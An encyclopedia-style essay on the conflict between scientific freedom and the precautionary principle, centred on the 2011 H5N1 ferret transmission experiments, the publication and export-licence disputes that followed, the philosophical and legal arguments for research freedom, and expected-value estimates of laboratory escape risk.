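# Rules against risky experiments: scientific freedom, precaution and whether researchers should comply

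## What is the conflict between scientific freedom and precaution?

Freedom of research is the claim that scientists may choose their questions and methods without outside interference, unless there is a strong reason against it. The precautionary principle may provide such a reason. It is a family of rules under which a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved the harm likely. The two ideas conflict over experiments that could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Governments, funding agencies and scientists themselves have all tried to limit such experiments, mostly in genetic engineering and in research on dangerous pathogens (organisms that cause disease). A dispute over bird flu research that began in 2011 involves nearly every part of this conflict.

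### The bird flu experiments of 2011

The H5N1 strain of avian influenza was devastating bird populations at the time. Few people had caught it, probably through direct contact with infected birds, but more than half of the known patients had died (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The virus did not spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had altered H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo, had a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for both projects.

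The teams thought the work was important because it answered whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals, an open question that health agencies had to act on. If it could, the people who monitor flu in birds needed to know which genetic changes to look for, and governments needed to know which vaccines to stockpile. Kawaoka called the research "urgent" in a commentary, according to KFF Health News' *Bird Flu Investigator Says Continuation Of Research Remains ‘Urgent’ Despite Moratorium*. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that he later said some of these changes were already circulating in wild strains, "so that risk already exists in nature".

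Critics feared that the virus would escape, or that someone hostile would use the papers to make it. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, an article on the controversy, quotes Fouchier himself calling his result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The researchers later pointed out that the infected ferrets had fallen only mildly ill and that none had died of the infection. In a Dutch parliamentary debate in March 2012, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2012), one member recalled that the SARS virus and the foot-and-mouth virus had both escaped from supposedly secure laboratories in the previous decade. The justice minister addressed the risk of deliberate misuse, replying that a terrorist group was unlikely to be able to build such a weapon with the knowledge then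 available. That knowledge did not include the two papers, which were still unpublished.

The editors of *Science* and *Nature* asked the NIH to review the manuscripts they had received, and the NIH turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on legitimate research that could be misused. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. According to the bioethics review *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board was more worried about misuse than accidents, at least at first. Its recommendation was not binding, so the journals and the authors were still free to publish everything.

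On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and on experiments with live viruses that already did. They said in a *Nature* press release, carried in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), that they were pausing because scientists had to explain the benefits of the work clearly and governments needed time for discussion. Fouchier acknowledged that he and others were also motivated by worry that a government might stop the work, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, a report from the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. The researchers extended the pause indefinitely after a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting proposed this in February, and declared it over in January 2013.

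Both papers were in print by then because the board had changed its mind. It met again in late March 2012 to read revised manuscripts, hear from the researchers and receive a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The majority judged that the revised texts would not help anyone do harm in the near term, that they could improve surveillance, and that withholding them would damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic. The six dissenters found Fouchier's data "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefits, since viruses in nature might evolve along other paths and existing surveillance could not catch a newly transmissible strain before it spread. The members disagreed about what a reader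 could do with Fouchier's manuscript. None of them opposed open science, and a better theory of scientific freedom would not have settled the dispute.

Fouchier still could not publish. Dutch officials wanted a say but had little law to work with, and they saw an export licence as "the only instrument available" (van der Bruggen, 2015, *Gain-of-Function Debate*). H5N1 was on a European Union list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and the controls covered written technology as well as the virus. Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible, told parliament that sending the manuscript to an American journal therefore counted as export. He thought the same of a Dutch journal, since it would have readers everywhere, though he granted that this was debatable. The research world was astonished, according to *Improving biosecurity* (2013), a report by the Royal Netherlands Academy of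 Arts and Sciences. The European regulation exempted basic research, and no one had ever applied it to a life-science manuscript.

Fouchier resisted at first. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), a post on the legal blog Arms Control Law. Erasmus then applied for the licence under protest, the government granted it in late April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June. The hospital still went to court to challenge the requirement on principle. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. It read the exception for basic research narrowly and held that the ferret experiments had a practical purpose. Defending the experiments as a way to prevent a pandemic had therefore made them look less like basic research. In mid-2015 an appeal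 court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the exception applied, because the hospital already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over.

### Safety, security and dual use

Biosafety protects against accidental infection, contamination or release from a laboratory, while biosecurity protects against theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological material or information.

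A locked door can help prevent both accidents and deliberate misuse, but a measure that works against one may do nothing about the other. American inspectors visited the Rotterdam laboratory in 2011 and again in March 2012 and found that it met US requirements for safety and physical security. Their inspections did not affect what a stranger might do with the published paper. Removing the methods from the paper would have done nothing about the virus that already existed. After 2012 the debate shifted towards accidents. Concern about them grew in 2014, when leading US government laboratories reported a series of lapses, including shipments of live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated.

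Dual-use research is research meant to do good whose results could also be used to do serious harm. Read loosely, the phrase covers almost everything. Koos van der Bruggen, the political scientist who wrote the slides on the Dutch case, told Arms Control Law that his pen would then count as a weapon. American policy therefore singles out "dual-use research of concern", which the NSABB defined as work that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The NSABB split over how directly someone could misuse Fouchier's data.

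Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Such research is routine in biology and not alarming in itself. The dispute is about research that makes pathogens more dangerous, for example by helping them spread between mammals. Officials and journalists have used the same term for both the broad category and this narrower one, and Epstein thinks the ambiguity complicated US policy and public debate for a decade.

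### Doing, funding and publishing

A rule can limit conducting an experiment, funding it, or publishing its results. In the H5N1 case, the authorities could have intervened at any of these stages but did so only at publication.

Before the work began, the Rotterdam laboratory needed a Dutch permit for research on genetically modified organisms. Bleker told parliament that officials had examined whether the laboratory protected its staff and kept the virus inside. They did not judge whether the research was worth doing. Ormel, a Christian Democrat member, complained that nobody anywhere asked the crucial question of whether scientists should do this kind of research at all. The NIH might have asked it when deciding whether to fund the work, but the United States then had no general policy on research that could create a pandemic pathogen. So the question came up after the viruses existed,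 Fouchier had described his in public, and two manuscripts were with the journals.

The stage at which research is restricted affects what the restriction can achieve. A limit on publication comes too late to prevent an accident in the original laboratory, and it keeps knowledge from health agencies as well as terrorists unless someone can arrange to share it selectively. The Dutch government did so once, for the WHO meeting in February 2012, when it licensed disclosure to nineteen named people, with an official in the room and the information to be returned at the end. It is hard to imagine running global flu surveillance that way, and the NSABB, which wanted a system of controlled access, acknowledged that none existed.

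A limit on funding acts earlier but binds only researchers who want that money. A limit on the experiment prevents both an accident and the misuse that could follow from it, but then nobody gets the knowledge, at least from that laboratory. The board concluded that reviewers should catch such problems early in a project. That is sensible, but they will not catch everything. If van der Bruggen is right, Fouchier's group was surprised that the virus became airborne. A reviewer at the funding stage may be no better at predicting results than the scientists are.

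### From professional norm to criminal prohibition

Rules against risky research also differ in what happens to someone who ignores them.

The weakest are professional norms, such as codes of conduct and the advice of expert committees. The Dutch academy issued a code of conduct on biosecurity in 2007, and Fouchier sat on its advisory board. Some people found it strange that he then made an airborne bird flu virus. Van der Bruggen, who helped to develop the code, thought they misunderstood it, because a code is meant to make scientists think about misuse and cannot settle whether a given experiment is acceptable. Scientists comply with such a norm by weighing the right considerations in good faith, which an outsider can hardly check. Committee advice is more specific, but it isn't binding. When the NSABB reviewed a paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus in 2005, it favoured publication.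 The editor-in-chief of *Science* said he would have published even if the board had voted against it, and doing so would have broken no rule. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) treats his remark as a warning about self-regulation.

A voluntary moratorium, a temporary halt that scientists agree to among themselves, is more definite. The 2012 pause covered specific experiments for a set period, so it was clear whether a signatory had kept the promise. Signatories who broke it would have faced their colleagues' anger, but scientists who never signed had made no promise.

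Some rules apply only to research that the government funds. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Scientists complied by not doing such work with federal money. A scientist who found a private backer did not breach the pause, and the experiment remained legal unless another law prohibited it, such as one on laboratory safety or the handling of listed pathogens. This may not help a university virologist with no other source of income, but it determines whether continuing the work breaks the law. Epstein points out that US policies up to 2024 all covered only government-funded research, and the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) acknowledges that halting all such work would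 take a new statute. A scientist who takes government money and hides the experiment, however, is engaging in evasion, which means breaking a rule in secret to get the result or avoid the penalty.

A licensing requirement reverses the default by making the activity unlawful until an official permits it, whoever funds it. Researchers comply by applying, telling the truth in the application and keeping to the licence's terms, but they need not agree with the rule. Erasmus complied with the Dutch rule while denying that the government had any right to impose it.

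The strongest kind of rule is a criminal prohibition, which offers no permit to apply for, so researchers can comply only by abstaining. Neither the Netherlands nor the United States had one that covered the ferret experiments. Outside biology, *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (Leins, Lau and Baldwin, 2020) reports that a 2019 French law makes it a crime to analyse judges' decisions by algorithm, with a five-year sentence.

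This order ranks rules by their penalties, but a rule with a weaker penalty, or none, can have a larger effect. The 2012 pause held up a line of research for a year despite having no legal force, whereas the licence requirement, which was enforceable by prison, delayed one paper by weeks.

### May society forbid it, and must the researcher obey?

Two questions run through the whole dispute. May society forbid the experiment? And if it does, must the researcher obey?

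A commentary published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in February 2012 insisted that the first question was political and that the public had a right to help answer it. Evans and colleagues argue that governments may sometimes restrict the communication of dangerous results, because only someone who values scientific autonomy above preventing any possible catastrophe could deny it. They add that repressive governments also cite danger to justify censorship. How large or likely a catastrophe must be to justify a ban is a separate question, and estimates of pandemic risk differ enormously.

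Answering the first question does not settle whether researchers should comply. Erasmus thought the licence requirement was wrong, but obeyed it and challenged it in court. A scientist might instead accept that society may ban some experiments, think one particular ban a disastrous mistake, and break it openly as an act of civil disobedience, though Fouchier did not do that. In 2015 Arms Control Law asked van der Bruggen what researchers with a similar paper should now do. He said the common opinion was that they still needed a licence. He did not know whether anyone would dare to simply publish and see what happened.

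## Why should scientists be free to choose their experiments?

Erasmus went to court over the export licence as a matter of principle. Airlines and chemical plants also work under safety rules, but few people think they have a special freedom to choose their own methods. If scientists have such a freedom, something about research must justify it.

Philosophers and scientists have offered four main justifications for scientific freedom: that free inquiry is part of personal autonomy, that scientists find the truth faster when they choose their own work, that citizens need knowledge the powerful have not shaped, and that research improves health and welfare. These arguments support different freedoms, such as the freedom to think about a virus, to publish a paper on it or to alter it in a laboratory. Of these three activities, only the laboratory work can start an outbreak by accident.

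### Freedom without limits

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and a public argument followed over whether the work was safe. In *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) examined a claim made repeatedly in petitions and letters to the editor around the University of Michigan, that scientists should have "full and unqualified freedom" to pursue any inquiry. If that were true, he pointed out, a researcher curious about the married lives of professors could study Stich in his bedroom without his consent, and another could test massive doses of plutonium on preschool children. The bedroom study would ignore his rights even though it would not injure anyone, so research can wrong people without endangering them. Stich concluded that free inquiry is "a qualified right", which must sometimes give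 way to other rights and moral principles.

Stich was correct, but few people disagreed with him. He noticed that defenders of the research rarely used this argument. Its critics mostly raised it to refute it.

Philip Handler, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended scientists' freedom to choose their experiments, but he concluded with great reluctance that some federal legislation was inevitable and perhaps desirable. *Chemical & Engineering News* reprinted part of his 1977 annual report in an editorial, *Philip Handler on recombinant DNA research*. He feared a law that would let officials decide which subjects scientists may investigate, as well as how. He thought each step in that direction would make the next one easier, and that science could end up "shattered". Other opponents of regulation alleged that some of its supporters wanted to use government power to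 suppress the ideas that might come out of the research.

Handler also believed that the hazards existed largely in the imaginations of a few scientists. Microbes exchange genes in nature on a vast scale, he argued, yet new pathogens rarely appear, and he knew of no epidemic that had begun with the thousands of clinicians and microbiologists who handled virulent pathogens every day. This argument concerns only one technique and would not justify an experiment with a serious hazard. His worry about subject matter applies more widely, because a government that may forbid dangerous research has a motive to call unwelcome research dangerous.

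A useful principle would therefore rule out the plutonium study without giving officials a list of forbidden topics. Knowing what scientific freedom is for helps us find one. The German philosopher Torsten Wilholt (2012) thinks debates about this freedom get stuck because people have forgotten the reasons for it. He writes that when people hear "free research", some think first of Galileo and others of Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor.

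### Personal autonomy

People need knowledge to be free, because without it they cannot examine their goals sensibly or pursue them effectively. A free person may therefore seek knowledge, and others should not interfere without a strong reason. Wilholt finds this argument in Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who inferred a human right to investigate every possible object of thought, in every direction and without limit.

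The argument from autonomy strongly supports freedom of thought. A state that forbade people to wonder how flu spreads would be trying to control their minds. The argument also gives some support to freedom to publish, since readers need knowledge for their own purposes. It is much weaker for an experiment that could infect the neighbours, because they have autonomy too and nobody has asked them to accept the risk. Someone who values autonomy has no obvious reason to put the researcher's choice ahead of theirs.

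Wilholt's more basic objection is that autonomy is at most a reason not to hinder individuals who seek, by their own efforts, knowledge that matters for their own freedom. Modern science is a joint enterprise, funded largely by the public. It sometimes produces knowledge that makes everyone freer, but this does not show that scientists must be free in how they produce it. Public roads also make everyone freer, he notes, and nobody demands freedom of road building. On this view, the NIH could have declined to pay for the ferret experiments without infringing anyone's autonomy.

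### Finding the truth efficiently

The epistemic (knowledge-based) argument is about science as a whole and does not depend on the rights of any one scientist. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave its best-known statement in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He argued against people who wanted to steer research towards public welfare. In January 1943, British scientists at a large meeting in London, encouraged by reports of Soviet planning, had resolved that research would no longer be an end in itself.

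Polanyi asks the reader to imagine a giant jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. Dividing the pieces among them would fail, because few of any one person's pieces would fit together. Giving everyone a full set would be little better. The helpers do best when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone places a piece, the rest can look for the next step it allows. If a single supervisor gave all the orders, the group would be no more effective than the supervisor alone. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

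1. Nobody can know in advance which lines of research will succeed.
2. The knowledge needed to judge the next step lies scattered among many specialists.
3. Science therefore advances fastest when researchers choose their own problems and respond to each other's published results.
4. Society wants the knowledge, so it should leave the choice to them.

Polanyi's argument supports open publication most strongly. He says that if scientists could not see each other's results, they would soon use up the problems they already had and progress would stop. The argument also supports the freedom to experiment, since most results come from laboratories.

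Polanyi's argument hardly addresses danger, however. He wants the person "most competent" to decide each step, and he lists three standards by which scientists judge a contribution: plausibility, scientific value and originality. Harm to outsiders is not among them. He compares science to a market, where Adam Smith's invisible hand coordinates buyers and sellers without anyone planning the result. Markets work badly when a sale harms people who aren't part of it, such as those living downstream of a factory, because the price doesn't account for that harm. A virologist who picks the most illuminating experiment may likewise fail to account for the risk to the public.

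Polanyi's warning that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill" also concerns something much more drastic than a safety rule. An authority that forbids one experiment leaves scientists free to choose any other. How much the ban hinders them depends on whether they can learn the same thing another way. Polanyi objected to control from outside science. Within his republic, referees and appointment committees exercise great power, and he accepted that they would sometimes suppress original work. *The New Republic of Science* (Pielke, 2026) reports that critics call this picture idealized, while admirers have treated it as a utopia worth striving for.

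In *Scientific freedom*, Wilholt (2010) reconstructs the argument more cautiously and concludes that it depends on several preconditions. In a 2012 essay, he argues that because people learn only afterwards which ideas were fruitful, a society should encourage many different approaches, and that freedom is the best way to do so. But this variety comes from individual researchers and small groups, so the argument supports their freedom and does not show that science as a body should be independent of all outside interference. Nor does it show that scientists alone should police dangerous research.

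Wilholt also thinks the epistemic argument is more convincing for the freedom to choose methods than for the freedom to choose questions. Extremely narrow assignments stifle creativity, but moderate limits on topics seem compatible with good science, as the many innovations from industrial laboratories suggest. This is a problem for people who want to restrict risky experiments, because they usually object to the method. In the H5N1 case, they objected to making a virus that had adapted to mammals, and few objected to asking whether it could.

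On this argument, freedom is only a means, so it can never be worth more than the knowledge it helps to find. Wilholt counts understanding, the pleasure of discovery and practical use as part of that worth. Some findings are still worth more than others, and he thinks what matters is their value to the members of the society that guarantees the freedom. These are often the people who would bear the risk. The argument can still hold when they are exposed to risk, but only if the knowledge is valuable enough to them and scientists cannot get it more safely.

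Some philosophers think it is a mistake to justify scientific freedom by the progress it brings. *The freedom we mean* (2021) warns that an authoritarian government can define progress to suit itself and then restrict academic freedom in the name of progress. The paper proposes to base the freedom on independent thinking, which it considers essential to creativity. That may be a better defence against authoritarian governments, but it gives little support for a freedom to run risky experiments, since a researcher who has to apply for a biosafety permit can still think independently.

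The unpredictability of science counts against banning research to prevent distant misuse of its results. Some critics of recombinant DNA wanted to stop the research because a future tyrant might use the knowledge to engineer human beings. Stich replied that nobody can tell which research will lead to such knowledge. Scientists had considered restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA, a minor and unexciting subject, yet work on them provided the crucial step towards recombinant DNA. To be sure of preventing the misuse, governments would have to curtail all of molecular biology. His reply is strong when the danger is remote and depends on many later discoveries, but less useful when the experiment itself may produce a dangerous organism.

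### Knowledge independent of those in power

Citizens in a democracy need to form political preferences that reflect their interests and values, and in a technological society they need scientific knowledge to do so. If the government can influence what scientists find, it can shape the opinions voters use to judge it, and so weaken its legitimacy. Research should therefore be independent of the government.

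According to Wilholt, this political argument has influenced constitutions more than the epistemic one. In 1792 the mathematician Condorcet recommended that no public power in France be allowed to block new truths that contradicted its policies or interests. The historian Friedrich Dahlmann, who proposed the clause on scientific freedom in an 1848 draft of a German constitution, wrote that science could not give up its power to inconvenience a government. Governments also need independent research. *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* (Gottstein and Matz, 2007) calls free research an indispensable condition for independent expert advice.

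In Wilholt's account, the political argument supports freedom from pressure towards particular results, whether from the state or from similarly powerful actors. He calls this macro-autonomy, a separation of powers between the government and whatever process decides which research takes place. The epistemic argument supports micro-autonomy, a researcher's freedom to choose a project. A scientist whose employer or funder forbids a particular experiment cannot complain on political grounds alone, unless the aim was to avoid an embarrassing answer.

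A government can keep evidence from citizens by banning the experiments that would produce it, as well as by blocking publication. Banning research on a drug, for example, makes it harder to discover that the ban was a mistake. The UN committee that monitors economic and social rights has pointed out that international conventions classify some substances as harmful and medically worthless, and that this impairs research on them. Yet there is credible evidence that some of these substances have medical uses, such as cannabis for certain kinds of epilepsy.

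This argument still holds when research puts third parties at risk, since they need trustworthy information about the danger as much as anyone. It gives them a reason to want independent science, including independent studies of laboratory accidents, but no particular reason to accept a hazardous experiment. A containment rule that applies to every laboratory, whatever its results, hardly threatens the independence that Condorcet and Dahlmann cared about. But a rule that officials can apply selectively does threaten it, so safeguards against censorship matter if the law sets the limits.

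### Health and welfare

The argument from benefits is the one most familiar to the public. Research produces medicines and other useful things in which people have a strong interest, and scientists produce more of them when they are free. In his foreword to the anthology *Scientific Freedom* (Giordano, Coggon and Cappato, 2012), the biologist John Sulston adds a better understanding of the human condition to these benefits and concludes that freedom in science is "of the highest importance to human wellbeing". *Experiments of Concern* (2008) similarly distinguishes between knowledge as presumably desirable in itself and knowledge as a means to health and longevity.

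This argument covers physical experiments directly, since nobody can develop a vaccine by thought alone. It also covers publication, because other people must learn of a discovery before they can use it. But anyone who defends an experiment by its effects on health must also count the people it might make ill. Stich thought the recombinant DNA question was easier because the main risks and the main benefits were both to life and health, so nobody had to put a price on a life to compare them.

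Benefits and harms may fall on different people. Stich imagines a policy, such as mass vaccination with a risky vaccine, that would almost certainly save 100,000 people but kill 1,000 others who would otherwise have lived. The policy would save far more people than it killed, but many people feel uneasy about it, and more so if the deaths rise to 50,000. A common explanation is that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to help.

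Stich found that he could not apply that principle, although it seems to favour a ban on risky research. Harming people means leaving them worse off than they would have been in the normal course of events. If research goes ahead in the normal course, a ban harms the patients whom the research would have saved. Otherwise the ban harms nobody, and the research harms the people it makes ill. Stich saw no way to choose between these baselines without a further theory. He is right that patients who go without a treatment matter too, but it is harder to say whom they could blame, whereas someone who catches a virus from a laboratory has a complaint against an identifiable person who took a risk without asking. The benefit argument can justify exposing outsiders to some risk, since societies accept such risks from cars and dams, but a researcher's belief that the work is important is not enough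 to show that the benefits are large.

### What the law protects

German law gives research some of its clearest protection. Article 5(3) of the constitution begins, "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free" (*Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' translation). The same article makes freedom of expression subject to general laws and to the protection of young people and personal honour, but it lists no such limits for research. The only explicit condition in Article 5(3) is that teachers owe allegiance to the constitution.

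German judges nevertheless find limits to this freedom in other parts of the constitution. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), the country's constitutional court, reviewed rules on genetically modified organisms. Growers had to report their plots to a register three months before sowing, take precautions against the spread of the organisms, and in some cases compensate neighbours whose crops the modified plants pollinated. The court held that Article 5(3) covers a scientist's questions, methods and "the actual conduct of a research project", so experiments have constitutional protection. But it upheld the rules because they protected human life and health, other people's property and occupations, and the natural environment, which also have constitutional status.

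The judges let the legislature act while the science was still uncertain, before there was a specific danger. But officials could require only the safeguards that were necessary and reasonable in each case. The law did not demand absolutely certain safeguards, the judges said, because that could amount to a ban on organisms that were legally on the market. The court added that the state must protect researchers from people who obstruct them, as opponents of genetic engineering did by destroying crops. The rules regulated the work without prohibiting it, so the judgment leaves open how the court would treat an outright ban on an experiment.

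Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is worded even more generously: "The arts and scientific research shall be free of constraint." The official explanation, in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*, derives this right mainly from freedom of thought and expression. It requires respect for human dignity and permits the same limits as Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows restrictions that are lawful and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as public safety and health. Article 13 has played little role in practice. A commentary from Eurac Research reports one explanation, that the EU has only modest powers over the arts and science, but expects the article to become more relevant. *Academic freedom in Europe* (2024) finds that the EU's Court of Justice has set a high standard for protecting the autonomy of academic institutions.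 That could help a university resist a hostile government, but it is less clearly useful to a researcher who objects to a biosafety rule.

Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". In *General comment No. 25* (2020), the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the treaty, interpreted this to mean that researchers should be able to define their aims and methods and, in principle, publish their results. A state may limit the freedom only by law, only to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society", and only in a way compatible with the nature of the right. If several measures would work, it must choose the least restrictive.

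The committee says that limits on the research process can be necessary, especially to protect the people the research affects, but that any limit on the content of research puts a "strict burden of justification" on the state. This is close to what Handler wanted. The committee acknowledges that applying the precautionary principle to research itself is controversial, and says that the principle applies more broadly to the uses of science. It also gives everyone the right to take part in decisions about the direction of science and in controlling its risks, so the people an experiment might harm have a claim under the same article as the scientist.

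The legal scholar Barry McDonald calls scientists' constitutional protection in the United States "a looming and unsettled question". The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press but does not mention research. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether there is a right to conduct research, according to *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of science*, and there is little precedent even on the right to communicate results.

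Lawyers have tried to bring experiments under the First Amendment in several ways. American courts protect some conduct, such as burning a flag in protest, because it expresses a message. The law professor Alta Charo has argued that expressive conduct probably includes acts of science, as Motherboard's *Genetic Engineering Is Probably Protected by the First Amendment* reported. But most scientists who alter a virus do so to find something out, usually without an audience. Another argument is that the right to publish findings means little without a right to produce them, but the same reasoning would protect a burglary committed to research a book. Ram (2017) classes both ideas as unhelpful analogies. She proposes that courts scrutinise a rule when the government regulates experiments in order to suppress the knowledge they would produce. *Democracy, individual rights and the regulation of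 science* suggests asking whether a restriction truly affects fundamental individual rights or mainly concerns general welfare, which elected governments should decide. A law on laboratory containment would probably pass either test, but a law against studying whether a government's favoured pesticide causes cancer probably would not.

### How strong is the presumption?

None of the four arguments gives scientists a right to do whatever they judge important. Together they support a presumption, so that the government has to justify a restriction and the researcher does not have to justify being free. Stich explains how one could work. The expected utility of a policy is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all the outcomes. A pure cost-benefit rule would ban an experiment whenever a ban had even slightly higher expected utility than permission. With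 a presumption for free inquiry, a ban must do better by some margin:

expected utility of a ban − expected utility of permission > *t*

Freedom has no weight of its own if *t* is zero, and the plutonium study goes ahead if *t* is infinite. Stich considers a value in between much more plausible than unlimited freedom, though he does not say how large *t* should be. He credits the philosopher Carl Cohen with defending such a view in 1977.

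*t* should probably depend on what the restriction is aimed at. Gosepath (2025), in *Academic Freedom in the Face of Tensions between Science and Morality*, observes that there seems to be a consensus that the search for truth does not justify every means, but that people disagree about whether there could ever be moral reasons to reject an established scientific conclusion. One test is therefore whether the authorities would still object if scientists could get the same result safely. Someone who fears only that a virus will escape would have no reason to, but someone who fears that terrorists will read the paper would still object to the knowledge itself. The epistemic and political arguments weigh heavily against suppressing knowledge, so *t* should be large for restrictions of that kind. They weigh less against controlling a physical hazard.

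The two cases can overlap. If making a transmissible virus is the only way to learn whether a particular change makes it transmissible, a rule against making it also prevents scientists from answering that question. The restriction is then harder to justify, and the government should have to show that other methods would answer enough of the question or that the danger is grave enough to leave it unanswered.

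The presumption in favor of scientific freedom is therefore modest for experiments that endanger people outside the laboratory. A government should have to identify the danger, explain how its rule would reduce it, and use the least restrictive measure that works. It should not have to prove that the harm will happen, and a scientist cannot defeat the rule merely by invoking freedom of research. Wilholt thinks such an appeal should start a public debate about the ends and means of science but never settle it.

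## When is a small chance of disaster reason enough to stop an experiment?

A government that does not have to prove harm must still decide how much danger justifies a restriction. Suppose a laboratory wants to make a flu virus more transmissible, and its safety officers think an escape is very unlikely but cannot rule it out. Officials could decide by expected value, multiplying the number of people an escape would kill by its probability and comparing the result with the number of lives the research is expected to save. They could adopt a weak precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about the danger is no excuse for doing nothing. A strong precautionary principle would require either that the laboratory show the work was safe before starting, or that officials compare only the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option with the least bad one.

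### Expected deaths

Imagine that each year the laboratory has a 0.1% chance of an escape that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is:

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 deaths per laboratory-year

A laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year. Almost every laboratory-year causes no deaths, but the research passes the test only if the benefits of each one are worth more than 10,000 lives. Benefits that a safer experiment could also provide do not count, because society can have them without taking this risk.

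The same calculation can also find the level of risk at which expected deaths equal lives saved. If the research would save 1,000 lives a year, that level is a 1 in 10,000 chance of the escape each year. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether it is higher or lower than that.

Ten years without an escape is weak evidence that a laboratory's yearly risk is below 0.1%, because a laboratory with a 0.1% risk has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. A hundred laboratories with that risk would have a 63% chance of at least one escape over ten years.

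### Two estimates for bird flu

For the H5N1 experiments, scientists have published risk estimates that differ by a factor of millions. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby called in the journal *mBio* for a moratorium on research intended to create new potential pandemic pathogens. They began with US records of accidents in high-containment laboratories, which showed four infections among workers in fewer than 2,044 laboratory-years, or at least a 0.2% chance per laboratory each year. Models of flu outbreaks suggested that one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrolled epidemic. Multiplying the two gave each laboratory a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. Records from a US government institute gave a higher risk, between 0.05% and 0.6% for each full-time worker.

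To get their range for the death toll, they assume that the virus would infect between about a quarter and somewhat over a third of humanity and kill 1% to 60% of those people. Evans and colleagues, who cite the article together with a 2015 erratum, put the toll at 20 million to 1.6 billion. Those figures give an expected loss of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. The invented laboratory above, at 10,000, would be near the bottom of that range.

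Fouchier replied in the same journal in 2015 that these numbers did not apply to his laboratory. None of the four infections involved a virus. His staff were experienced, wore respirators and kept the ferrets in sealed, negative-pressure enclosures. They had also received an H5N1 vaccine, and anyone exposed would have received antiviral drugs and gone into isolation. He lowered his risk estimate for each safeguard and concluded that an infection would escape from his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of this risk is over three million times higher.

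Fouchier's objections to the data are reasonable. Bacterial and fungal infections in various American laboratories may be a poor guide to the risks of flu research in a purpose-built one in Rotterdam, and the highest death tolls assume a fatality rate that may be wrong for viruses that made ferrets only mildly ill. But his own figure is hard to believe, because multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives the right answer only if one failure does not make the others more likely. A careless worker or a badly run laboratory can cause several to fail at once. For example, a worker who does not notice an exposure will not ask for antiviral drugs or go into isolation.

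The benefits are at least as uncertain, since supporters have no accepted estimate of how many lives the work saves. The philosopher Heather Douglas told New Humanist in 2022 that she had yet to hear of an actual application to public health. If she is right, the research fails the test even at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. A defender has to argue either that the benefits are worth thousands of lives a year or, as Fouchier did, that the risk is far below that range.

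### When the safety argument is wrong

A figure like one in 33 billion years is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained why in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted partly by fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. A risk assessment gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the probability of disaster overall, which includes the possibility that the assessors made a mistake:

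P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

Suppose experts calculate the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but their safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong the risk is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of error then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, which is a hundred times the risk they calculated. The total risk is therefore about one in 10 million, and almost all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. Lowering the calculated risk to one in a trillion would barely change the total. A second safety argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first would help much more.

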